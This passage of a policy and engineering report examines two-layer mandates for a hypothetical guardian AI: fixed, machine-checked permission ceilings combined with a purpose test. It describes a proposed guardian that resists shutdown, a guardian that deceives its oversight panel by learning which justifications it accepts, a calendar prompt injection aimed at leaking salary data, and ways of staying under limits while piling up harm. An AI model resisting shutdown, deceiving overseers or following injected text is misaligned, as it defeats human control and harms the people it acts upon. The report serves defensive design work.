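# Two-layer mandates for a guardian AI: fixed permission limits combined with a purpose test

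## What a guardian AI is and what a two-layer mandate does

A guardian AI is an AI system with authority to enforce an agreed set of rules on people, states or other AI systems. The rules might ban invading other countries, making certain weapons, or training AI systems above some level of capability. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from people who expect a dangerous period in which new technology lets small groups do enormous harm and gives rival states reasons to strike first.

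A guardian AI strong enough to stop an invasion could also do many other things, so any proposal for one needs a mandate, meaning the document and technical settings that state what the guardian may do and why. A two-layer mandate combines ceilings with a purpose test. Ceilings are hard limits on the guardian's actions that a simple program can check without judging the reasons for an action. The purpose test allows an action within those limits only if it serves a stated aim in an acceptable way.

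### The night-watchman proposal

Neyman (2025) gives one of the more concrete descriptions of a guardian AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system well beyond human ability, with perhaps a year or two between a world like today's and one with ASI. The scenario assumes that researchers have learned to train AI systems people can trust. A leading state or coalition would then build a superhuman system whose only job is to keep the peace, possibly as the centrepiece of a treaty between the two powers. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps a monopoly on force, and does little else.

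Neyman gives the system these duties:

- prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, leaving ordinary crime to states
- watch the world closely enough to do so, with minimal intrusion
- prevent competing ASIs, by stopping the training runs or by auditing the systems, while improving itself so that it can safely tolerate more capable AI over time
- resist shutdown or changes to its aims, except through procedures that the founders agreed in advance
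- block premature claims to space
- prevent other kinds of early, permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI enforces
- prevent underhanded negotiating tactics, such as extortion

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

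Neyman expects disputes about what these duties mean. The founding powers would settle the foreseeable ones by explicit compromise before the system exists, and Neyman concedes that China might sign only if there were a carve-out for Taiwan. For later disputes, a group of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help could decide what the system should do, much as a court interprets a statute. Alternatively, the system could follow a written instruction for resolving ambiguity, such as simulating what a named panel of people would agree to, or working out a fair bargain among the world powers in proportion to their strength. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers to change the duties or retire the system, but would not name today's powers in that clause, since they may not matter in a hundred years.

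Almost all of this describes what the system is for. The post sets no fixed limit on the number of interventions, the force used in each, the places the system may watch, or the economic activity that Neyman would let it carry out to gain resources. "Minimal" intrusion and "underhanded" tactics require a new judgment in each case. Sparing human life comes closest to a hard limit, but Neyman presents it as a prediction of how the system would behave. One variant in the post splits the night watchman into three systems. One chooses actions, a second verifies that they fall within the night watchman's purview, and a third carries them out. The second system would still have to check actions against a purview written as purposes.

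Readers of the post pointed out this weakness. One asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began killing a regional minority that then tried to secede. Another objected that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, because each side uses whatever leverage it has. A third suggested something closer to a checkable limit, in which AI investigators could search widely for self-replicating weapons if their operators wiped the AIs' memories afterwards and released only the official report.

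Older proposals have the same structure. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a mildly superhuman system with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, which would hold back dangerous technology while humanity decided what it wanted. Its goals include helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and it has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. A program could check one of its requirements, the duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, though Goertzel calls that figure somewhat arbitrary. In February 2023, the researcher David Dalrymple suggested, in a remark quoted in *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, that a night watchman able to threaten force should perhaps do nothing except defend boundaries, which is a much narrower purpose than Neyman's.

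### Rules, standards and least privilege

Suppose a guardian acts mainly by issuing orders, such as to pull troops back from a border or halt a training run. A ceiling might be "no more than 20 orders a month", and a purpose test might be "only to keep the peace, and only where a warning would not be enough". A program between the guardian and the outside world applies the ceiling by counting each month's orders and blocking any after the twentieth. To apply the purpose test, somebody has to look at the troops, the border and the likely effect of a warning, and decide whether the order is justified.

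Lawyers call the first kind of provision a rule and the second a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. "Drive no faster than 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Neyman needs a panel because someone has to decide, case by case, what a mandate made of standards requires.

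Kaplow treats the choice between rule and standard as separate from the choice between simple and detailed law. A ceiling can therefore be elaborate, with different caps for different regions or kinds of order, and still be a rule as long as the drafters fix its content in advance. Rules tend to forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, and adding detail reduces these errors without eliminating them. The cap of 20, for example, would block a twenty-first order that might have stopped a war and allow a third order whose real use is to bully a small country over fishing rights.

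Permission ceilings also developed separately in engineering. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for controlling access to computers. Under one of them, the principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when they suspect that someone has misused a privilege.

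To apply least privilege, someone must know in advance what the job requires. That is easy for a payroll program, but a guardian's needs depend on which wars other people try to start. Its drafters would therefore have to set ceilings somewhat above the power they expect it to use, and least privilege doesn't specify how the guardian should behave within that margin. Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of a "prescript" points towards a purpose test. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and it leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. For example, a change of permissions might have to wait a day, or until a second person requests the same change, or until a signal that works like a court order arrives. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that computer systems of the time had hardly developed the idea.

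### Why a program can check one layer and not the other

A program can check whether an action stays within fixed limits, but the information it receives may not reveal the action's purpose. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) illustrates this problem with payment credentials. Suppose a user wants an assistant to pay one invoice of at most $50 to one merchant this week. A cryptographic token can enforce the limits on merchant, amount and time by working only for payments that meet all three. But a $50 payment to that merchant on the same day could settle the invoice or be a bribe, and the transaction data would not show which.

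Mittal and Thakkar express the gap using two sets. *A* contains the operations that the mechanism permits, and *I* contains those that the issuer meant to allow. An operation in *A* but not in *I* is a false permit, and one in *I* but not in *A* is a false denial. The mechanism is sound if it gives no false permits (*A* ⊆ *I*) and complete if it gives no false denials (*I* ⊆ *A*). Their proofs concern *A* and a declared *I*. They leave it to policy to determine whether the declared *I* captures what people wanted, because mathematics cannot settle that.

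An order to withdraw troops 50 kilometres from a border has the same problem as the $50. The guardian might issue it to prevent an invasion or to leave a country defenceless against its neighbour, and the wording, the recipient and the place in the monthly count would be identical. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a related difficulty in today's AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. People express a policy at one level of description and have to enforce it at another, which the paper calls a semantic gap. An ordinary computer has layers that help with this. The operating system controls which files a browser may write to, and the browser, which works at the level of websites, controls which sites receive which cookies. AI agents lack such layers.

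Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, do not think a better program could close the gap, at least for agents working on a user's behalf. Anyone can check afterward whether an action stayed under budget and used only permitted tools, but no one can confirm in the same way that it did what the user wanted. User feedback is a poor substitute because people judge a decision by how it turned out and accept results they never asked for. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report the two results separately, with a pass or fail for the rules and an openly uncertain estimate for the intent.

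Their argument applies only partly to a guardian, because a mandate's purpose is a public text, unlike a user's private wishes. A panel can rule on whether an order served that purpose, and its ruling would settle the dispute as a court's would. The ruling would still be a judgment based on incomplete facts about what an army would have done, and the program counting orders could not have made it.

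### How the two layers combine

A two-layer mandate permits only the actions that pass both layers. *A* is still the set of actions within every ceiling, and *J* is the set of actions that pass the purpose test in the opinion of whoever applies it. The permitted set is then *A* ∩ *J*. The fishing order is in *A* but, if the judges apply the test correctly, outside *J*. The twenty-first order, which might have stopped a war, is in *J* but outside *A*. The guardian may not issue either order. Under what this report calls the narrowing rule, the purpose test may forbid actions in *A* but may never permit actions outside it.

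This arrangement is attractive because it limits the guardian's power even when the judging goes wrong. *J* is an estimate, and a clever or faulty guardian might persuade its judges of nearly anything. But *A* ∩ *J* is always contained in *A*, so even if the judges approve everything, the guardian has exactly the power that the ceilings allow. This protection depends on well-chosen ceilings, because a cap on the number of orders does not limit the harm a single order can do. The purpose test removes false permits that the ceilings let through, but it cannot reverse a false denial by the ceilings, so the hard limit may sometimes stop the guardian from doing what everyone would have wanted.

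Software engineers have begun to describe the same structure on a small scale. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), for example, the user's current request becomes a short-lived certificate that limits which of its permitted tools an agent can use.

A two-layer mandate can fail in two ways. In the first, called "ceiling as target", the guardian habitually acts up to its permission limits, and the purpose test stops restricting it. In the second, called "the ratchet", appeals to purpose raise the limits step by step, and the limits are rarely lowered.

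### What evidence there is

Very little of the literature deals directly with such mandates. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, found no established body of work on a bounded governing role for a superintelligence and drew instead on related work on political legitimacy, delegation to unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts, the division of authority between levels of government, the old debate about rule by guardians, and technical methods for keeping AI systems under control. Rost doubts that people could oversee a system so much more capable than themselves. Even less work addresses the specific pairing of ceilings with a purpose test, and the proposals by Neyman and Goertzel are untested sketches.

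Most claims about how a two-layer mandate would behave rest on comparison. The nearest technical relatives are permission systems for today's AI agents. Researchers can measure how often these systems block actions they should allow or allow actions they should block, but the stakes are payments and files, and the agents are far weaker than a guardian would be. Delegation theory studies how one party hands power to another whose interests or knowledge differ. It offers careful arguments about when to fix limits and when to leave discretion, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions about both parties. Human institutions that combine fixed powers with a stated purpose have track records, some of them long, that include failures. However, the officials in those institutions were roughly as clever as the people supervising them, which may not be true of a guardian AI.

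## Choosing between limits alone, purpose alone and both

Before writing either layer, a drafter has to decide whether the mandate needs both. The guardian could work under limits alone, which would allow any order within the monthly cap, whatever the reason. Or it could work under a purpose alone, as Neyman's night watchman mostly would. Either design is simpler to write and run than a combined mandate. The best arguments for each come mainly from writing about today's AI systems or law in general, and apply to a guardian only by analogy.

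### Limits alone

People who disagree about a guardian's purpose can still check whether it has stayed within a fixed limit. If the mandate caps the guardian at 20 orders a month, Chinese and American officials can each count the orders without trusting the other's view of what they were for. The two governments might never agree on what "keeping the peace" requires around Taiwan, but both might accept a limit of 20. They would still have to agree on what counts as one order, since an instruction to forty garrisons could count as one or forty, but they could negotiate that before the guardian exists.

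A ceiling also works without relying on an AI system's judgment. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, makes this case for coding agents. In auto mode, a feature of a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a second AI model reads the conversation before the agent acts and decides whether the action matches what the user asked for. This is a small purpose test. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the model may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous. Willison distrusts AI-based defences against hostile text hidden in the files and web pages an agent reads, because the same defence can give different answers on different runs. Willison prefers a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed restrictions on files and network connections.

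Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has published a design based on a similar preference. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes shrinking the agent's powers instead, "so there is less to judge in the first place". Each task starts from a prewritten template, which might let an agent read three named database tables for ten minutes. The system grants only the template permissions that the person behind the task also holds, and refuses everything else.

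Permissions can then only shrink as the task goes on. In Silverlock's example, a nightly accounting agent fetches a report from a payment processor and compares it with the company's ledgers. Before the agent sees the ledgers, the system cuts the agent's connections to the processor and to vendor support, so the agent can only post a short summary to the finance team. Silverlock would not count an instruction to keep the data private as a limit, because "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary".

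Silverlock states that these controls don't prove that every permitted output is safe, and that coarse limits block harmless work as well as harmful work. The accounting agent is also an easy case, because it does the same job every night. A guardian would need much wider limits, which would leave more to judgment.

### Purpose alone

The case for a purpose test starts from situations that nobody foresaw, such as the war that a twenty-first order would have stopped. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own models. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, consists mostly of considerations to weigh. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment without a checklist. When Anthropic announced the document, it acknowledged that fixed rules make a model more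 predictable and easier to test, but warned that a model can apply them badly in situations their writers did not anticipate.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to a passage from the new text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't foresee, where they most need its abilities. The passage also describes the opposite fault, in which a model "privately decides" what someone really wants and puts its own judgment in place of theirs.

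Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on purpose alone. Anthropic keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaves most rules as defaults that users and developers can change, but sets firm limits where people need protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why more intelligence would not make written rules unnecessary. A clever enough model can often do without detailed guidance in mathematics, where there is a right answer to find, but intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make those choices itself and people would have no text to argue about.

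OpenAI also has its models follow a ranked set of instructions rather than pursue the goal of benefiting humanity on their own. A guardian told only to keep the peace would have the kind of broad goal that OpenAI chooses not to give a chatbot.

The firm limits in these documents also differ from the fixed permission limits of a two-layer mandate, because a model learns them in training and needs judgment to recognise that a request would contribute to a catastrophe. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Anthropic adds that it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a guardian would be highly specialised. The documents are good evidence that leading developers think capable systems need judgment, but much weaker evidence that judgment alone would be enough for a system able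 to destroy an army's weapons.

Kaplow offers a more general way to choose, by comparing costs. Writing a rule means working through cases that may never arise. A standard is cheaper to write, but people must work out what it means each time they plan an action or judge one. In simplified form, let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, *r* and *s* the costs of applying each of them once, and *n* the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when

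*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, or equivalently *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose the rule takes 1,000 days of expert work to write and 1 day to apply each time, while the standard takes 100 days to write and 31 to apply. After 30 uses, the rule takes less work overall. A guardian that inspects data centres thousands of times a year should therefore use a rule for inspections. One that has to stop an invasion once in a decade might do better with a standard, since most of the rules written to cover every possible kind of invasion would never be used.

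Kaplow also expects people to follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules wherever states need to know in advance what will make the guardian intervene. The comparison doesn't account for how hard a guardian's mistakes may be to remedy. When an ordinary citizen violates a standard, a court can often order compensation afterwards, but if a guardian wrongly disarms a country, its neighbour may invade before any panel meets.

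### A text that its author can rewrite

Somebody also has to hold the guardian and its operator to the purpose. Hall (2026), a political economist who studies constitutional design, objects in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its constitution and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure that bound his successors. On this view, a text binds its author only if the author would lose something by breaking it. Hall's contrasting example is England after 1688, where the Crown had reasons to keep its word because changes to taxes and to the terms of royal loans needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove the monarch.

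OpenAI is in much the same position. It writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company's partial answer is that publishing the rules makes any change to them public. Mowshowitz compared the Spec before and after the October revision and found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects from the top level of authority to one that users can override. According to an AI model Mowshowitz consulted, this made no practical difference. The published changelog included the change, but nobody outside OpenAI had to approve it.

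Hall's objection also applies to numerical limits, because an operator who can edit a purpose can also raise a limit from 20 to 200. A mandate that relies on purpose alone is still more vulnerable, because other governments would notice the new limit, whereas an operator can interpret "keep the peace" a little more broadly each year without editing the text.

Hall's remedy is to move some of the power outside the company. As a first step, Hall suggests a board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and perhaps the authority to delay a model's release by 90 days. The enforcer could be a private trust or an insurer, provided the company can't dismiss it or rewrite its contract alone. A 90-day delay would be useless against an invasion, but the condition that the company can't dismiss its enforcer alone applies directly to a guardian's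 operator.

### Handing over every decision

Suppose the purpose clause is fixed and nobody can rewrite it. Under purpose alone, the guardian still decides everything that falls within it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out what someone would have to believe about an agent to hand it every decision. They call the person handing over the decision the principal. Let *M* be a menu of possible acts, *B*(*M*) the act the agent would choose from it, and *u* the principal's utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the principal values them. Universal delegation is rational if

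E[*u*(*B*(*M*))] ≥ E[*u*(*a*)] for every menu *M* and every act *a* on it,

where E is the average that the principal expects. In words, the principal never expects to do better by choosing an act directly.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that this holds only under near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

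The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to make it irrational for the founders to delegate every decision to the guardian. Suppose that, on learning the guardian's beliefs and values, the founders would prefer to warn an aggressor, while the guardian would prefer to disarm it. Suppose also that there is a choice between two plans that are identical unless the guardian has exactly those beliefs and values, in which case one plan warns the aggressor and the other disarms it. The guardian would choose the plan that disarms, so the founders would do better to keep this decision and choose the warning plan themselves.

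The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The principal and the agent both maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
- The agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- When the agent is indifferent between two acts, it might choose either.
- The principal prefers some guaranteed outcome to another.
- The set of acts is rich enough to combine any two, so that one happens if some event occurs and the other happens if it doesn't.

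Real neural networks may not have such tidy preferences. Herrmann and colleagues argue that opacity only makes the problem harder, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The assumption about combining acts matters more for a guardian. Many of the menus of options in the proof would never come up in practice, so the theorem is a weaker objection to a guardian with a narrow job than to one with a general licence to do good.

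A principal can tolerate more disagreement when delegating only a limited range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. A timid adviser puts the chance at 60% on days when it will rain and 40% on days when it won't, and the principal knows this. Whatever the price, letting the adviser decide is never worse on average than the principal deciding without the adviser's estimate. Yet at a price of 0.9 the adviser refuses the ticket even on rainy days, when the principal would buy it after learning the estimate. The two differ only in their beliefs, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that limited delegation can also benefit the principal when values differ, if the agent is accurate enough or has access to good enough options.

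Ceilings limit delegation in roughly this way. They also reduce what Herrmann and colleagues call reach, the range of acts and problems open to the agent. An agent with greater reach may find better options than the principal has, or much worse ones. If the drafters know what the worst options are, ceilings can rule them out, which a cap on numbers alone wouldn't do.

### What the second layer adds

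The argument for both layers is that each catches mistakes the other misses. Silverlock sees the Cloudflare design and Google's Beyond Zero, which puts a reasoning engine behind each access decision, as complementing each other in a similar way. The fixed limits reduce the number of possible actions the engine must judge. Willison's preference for sandboxes is also compatible with using both layers, since an AI check could run inside a sandbox.

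A purpose test doesn't help, though, when the ceilings already exclude every harmful use of a power, because it can then only block harmless ones. A guardian limited to looking at public satellite images of known military bases probably doesn't need a panel to approve each look.

The purpose test gives false comfort when the judges depend on the guardian's own account. Silverlock warns that an attacker can influence what a model reports through the same material that influences what it does, so it calls for records from outside the model. A guardian that has mistaken a military exercise for an invasion will report an invasion, and a panel that sees only the report will approve the response. Deliberate deception would be worse. Suppose 40 improper orders fall within the fixed limits and the panel normally catches three in four, so ten get through. If the guardian has learned which explanations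 the panel believes, and issues only orders it can justify with one of them, nearly all 40 could get through.

Reviewers also get tired. Silverlock would reserve human approval for decisions that warrant it, because people asked to approve every step start doing so without thinking. Having two layers may also make people careless about each. Drafters may accept loose limits because a panel will review every order, and the panel may approve orders with little scrutiny because the limits exist. This is a guess based on ordinary human behaviour, but if it is right, the mandate would be weaker than a single layer that people took seriously.

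### Matching the design to the power

A drafter can make this choice separately for each power the guardian holds. Limits alone suit frequent, predictable actions whose worst permitted use everyone could accept, such as routine inspections of data centres. Limits alone may also be the only option when the founding powers can agree on a numerical limit but not on a purpose.

Using a purpose test alone requires much stricter conditions. The cases should be rare and varied, mistakes should be easy to undo, and someone other than the guardian or its operator should make the final decision about what the purpose means. A power to advise governments about emerging dangers might qualify, but a power to use force would not unless the founders were almost certain that the guardian shared their values.

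Using both layers makes sense for powers such as ordering troops back from a border, where the guardian needs room to respond to events and a single misuse within the limits could still do grave harm. But the purpose test is worth having only if the judges have evidence that doesn't come from the guardian and enough time to examine it. Otherwise, the drafter would do better to tighten the fixed limits.

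## Writing ceilings that a machine can check

To write a ceiling, a drafter has to turn a worry about the guardian into a comparison that a program can make. For example, "Do not bully small countries" might become "Send withdrawal orders only to states on this list," which a program can check using only the recipient's name and the list. Most practical knowledge about doing this comes from permission systems for today's AI agents.

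### A drafting procedure

Drafters can begin by listing every channel through which the guardian could affect the outside world, such as orders to governments, control of machines, payments and requests to other AI systems. They will probably miss some, so the program should refuse anything the mandate doesn't expressly permit. For each channel, they then decide what counts as one action, what the limits are, and where the program will get the facts it needs.

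Eight kinds of limit cover most of what a program can decide:

| Kind of limit | Example for a guardian | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | It may issue warnings, inspection demands, withdrawal orders and disabling orders, and nothing else | The type of action with a list |
| Named target | It may order back only the forces of states that signed the treaty | The recipient with a register |
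| Quantity | One order may disable at most 2% of a country's working tanks | The number in the order with an outside count of tanks |
| Rate | It may issue no more than 20 orders a month | The log of earlier orders with the cap |
| Duration | A flight ban lasts at most 72 hours | The ban's start and end times |
| Reversibility | It may switch a radar off but not destroy it | The type of action with a list of reversible ones |
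| Expiry date | Its power to halt training runs ends on a fixed date unless the founders renew it | Today's date with the expiry date |
| Co-signature | A disabling order needs signatures from two of three named officials | The signatures with the officials' public keys |

The program relies on engineers to sort actions into reversible and irreversible in advance, and they may get some wrong.

Co-signatures need a precise definition too. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested airline service agents that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers pushed back instead of agreeing. When the rule was only in its instructions, an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs. When a program withheld the booking tools until the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", there were none. This result was guaranteed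 because the program and the scoring used the same test, and Sikaroudi admits that the test would accept "yes, but not that one". A guardian's officials should therefore sign the exact order with a cryptographic key.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, offers a useful question for checking a draft: does permission for any action depend on the AI model being truthful about its intent? If so, the drafters have accidentally written a purpose test. A limit of "no more than 20 non-emergency orders" fails this check if the guardian decides what counts as an emergency.

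Drafters also need to check the ceilings against each other. If one requires a 24-hour wait before an order and another makes the co-signatures lapse after an hour, the guardian can never issue the order. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, built a program that looks for such conflicts before the permissions take effect. In a banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain. It also checks whether an agent could hold two permissions that are dangerous together.

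### Checking each action before it happens

The check has to run outside the AI model, in software that the model can't persuade or edit. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes such a system for AI agents, the Open Agent Passport. Applied to a guardian, it would work like this:

1. The guardian proposes an action in a fixed format that gives its type, target and amount.
2. The software that would carry out the action holds it and sends the proposal to the checking program.
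3. The program confirms that the mandate is in force and permits this type of action.
4. It compares each detail with the relevant limits and refuses the action if any limit is broken.
5. It signs a record of the proposal, the decision and the reason.
6. The software carries out the action only if the program has allowed it.

If the program is unavailable or can't find the relevant limits, the action is blocked. No AI model takes part in the decision. The median decision in Uchibeke's measurements took 53 milliseconds. The design also lets the program refer an action to a person, but the version Uchibeke tested didn't yet do so.

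Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a program refuses a request from an agent that has been fooled. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant takes this as an instruction and tries to open the salary records. The program refuses because the task covers only reading the calendar, so it doesn't have to recognise the invitation as an attack.

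Uchibeke's company, which makes the system, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, which gave the agent no permissions and a spending limit of $0, none of 879 did. The result is good evidence that people couldn't talk their way past the program, but because the policy allowed no payments, it is weak evidence of how well such a program separates good payments from bad ones.

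In their survey, Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the AI model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one close to the resource. A program running beside the guardian might have information about the crisis that prompted an order. A check built into the transmitter would have access only to the recipient and the text, but no order could leave without passing it. They recommend using several checks together.

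A ceiling should also apply to what an action does, however the guardian words it. For example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command written as "git -C . push". In its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic says such rules are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox when a restriction must hold. Similarly, a cap on "orders" would miss a threat that the guardian phrased as advice, so the cap should count every message to a government.

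Claude Code's way of resolving conflicts between its rules is worth copying. Claude Code applies prohibitions first, then rules that require a person's approval, then permissions. A narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad prohibition, so a drafter who adds a permission to a mandate built this way can't accidentally loosen an existing prohibition.

All of this assumes that the checking program works as intended, and a guardian's founders would probably want a proof that it does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. Twelve enforced the permissions without relying on an AI model's judgment, but none of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

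### Permissions as tokens

Many computer systems check each request against a list of who may do what. Capability-based security, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces to Dennis and Van Horn, instead uses unforgeable tokens called capabilities. Each capability identifies a particular resource and lets its holder use that resource in the ways the token allows.

This helps with the confused deputy problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a program with authority being tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Suppose a guardian has standing power over every army in the treaty, and a government feeds it false reports so that it will order a rival's troops away from a border. If the guardian held tokens only for the two armies in an unrelated crisis, it could not give that order. The protection depends on whoever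 issues the tokens, since the same false reports might persuade the issuer to grant a new one.

In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, one program issues tokens and another checks them just before each action. Their sample banking policy grants a token for a single transfer, valid for 30 seconds, and only to an agent that already has permission to read the account balance. The issuer signs the token, so changing its time limit or number of uses would invalidate the signature. The checking program also tracks uses and cancellations, and confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one that received it. Without these checks, an agent could copy a single-use token and use it twice. A guardian AI's token might allow it to order one brigade to withdraw, once, before noon tomorrow.

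Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the system on two standard sets of attacks that use hostile text to try to redirect an agent. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, no attack succeeded, though they ran each test only once.

### Small actions that add up

A program can apply every limit correctly and still allow far more than the drafters intended. Suppose a country has 10,000 working tanks, and the guardian may disable up to 2% of the working tanks with each order and issue 20 orders a month. The first order can disable 200 tanks. If the guardian uses its full allowance and nobody repairs or replaces the tanks, the number disabled after *n* orders is

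10,000 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

That gives about 3,324 tanks after one month and 9,922 after a year. By then the guardian has disarmed the country almost completely without breaking a limit. A monthly cap that resets on the first of the month has another weakness, since the guardian could issue 20 orders on 31 January and 20 more on 1 February.

The repair is a cumulative budget, which limits the total over a rolling period. Leaving aside how high the figure should be, suppose the guardian may disable no more than 500 of the country's tanks in any 365 days. Before each order, the program adds the number requested, *x*, to the number already used in that period, *u*, and allows the order only if

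*u* + *x* ≤ 500.

The first two orders could disable 200 and 196 tanks, for a total of 396. The program would refuse a third order for 192, because the total would reach 588, but would allow one for up to 104.

Budgets like this are easy to leave out. Uchibeke's sample permissions limit each payment to $5,000 and daily spending to $25,000. But Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 of the system judges each action separately, so many small transfers could together exceed a total limit. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

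Budgets can also fail when several actions happen at once. Suppose 104 tanks remain in the budget and two parts of the guardian, working on different borders, each ask to disable 100. If the program reads the balance for both requests before recording either, it will approve both and the total will reach 596. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, documented 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their spending budgets and reproduced this fault in an experiment, where agents sharing a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. The agents never overspent with any of three more careful designs, one of which was an ordinary counter with a lock.

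*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves the most an action might use before it starts, then replaces that figure with the measured amount. If the system can't tell what happened, it counts the maximum as used. Reserving first matters because discovering an overrun afterwards doesn't undo the action. Cautious estimates tie up the budget, however. Khan's default method reserved about four to six times what was actually used. A guardian that reserved five times what it needed would commit its whole budget of 500 to an operation against 100 tanks, and couldn't act elsewhere until it had reported the result.

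A budget works only for quantities that can be added up, and some harms have no natural unit. For example, shipping records, satellite images and phone locations might each be harmless for the guardian to see, but together they could identify every member of an opposition movement. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such combined use "aggregation bounds". They found that, of their seven requirements, this one was met least well, and none of the ten families of mechanism they examined covered it more than partially.

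Drafters can ban particular combinations of permissions, for example by refusing the guardian access to phone locations once it has access to a country's political membership lists. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a system that uses an agent's history to reject prohibited combinations. Its guarantee holds only if the system decides requests one at a time and the listed restrictions are adequate, so someone still has to think of each dangerous combination in advance.

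### Permissions that contain other permissions

Some permissions are so general that they make the rest of the list irrelevant. If an agent may run any program on a computer, a ban on deleting files with the file manager achieves little, because the agent can write a program that deletes them. In the terms used earlier, the set *A* of permitted operations includes everything the guardian can bring about with its permissions, which may be much more than the drafters wrote down.

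A permission that looks specific can grant general powers. Anthropic's example is a Claude Code rule that allows any command beginning with "devbox run". Devbox runs other commands, so the rule also allows "devbox run rm -rf .", which deletes files. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command they want to allow. Similarly, a rule meant to cover harmless uses of git, a program for managing versions of code, can allow an option that makes git run any program the agent names.

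A guardian's mandate should ban general-purpose permissions and replace them with specific ones. Permission to run arbitrary software is general, and so is permission to spend without restriction, because money can buy equipment, services and people's help. "Pay these five suppliers for electricity" is much safer than "spend up to $10 million a month". The mandate should limit software installation in the same way since, as Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent that installs a package gains whatever abilities the package has.

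Before approving a permission, drafters can ask an expert to find the most damaging thing the guardian could do using only that permission. Refusing permissions that are too dangerous will sometimes mean accepting a weaker guardian. For example, a guardian that can use only prewritten tools may be unable to respond to a weapon nobody anticipated.

### Power passed to sub-agents

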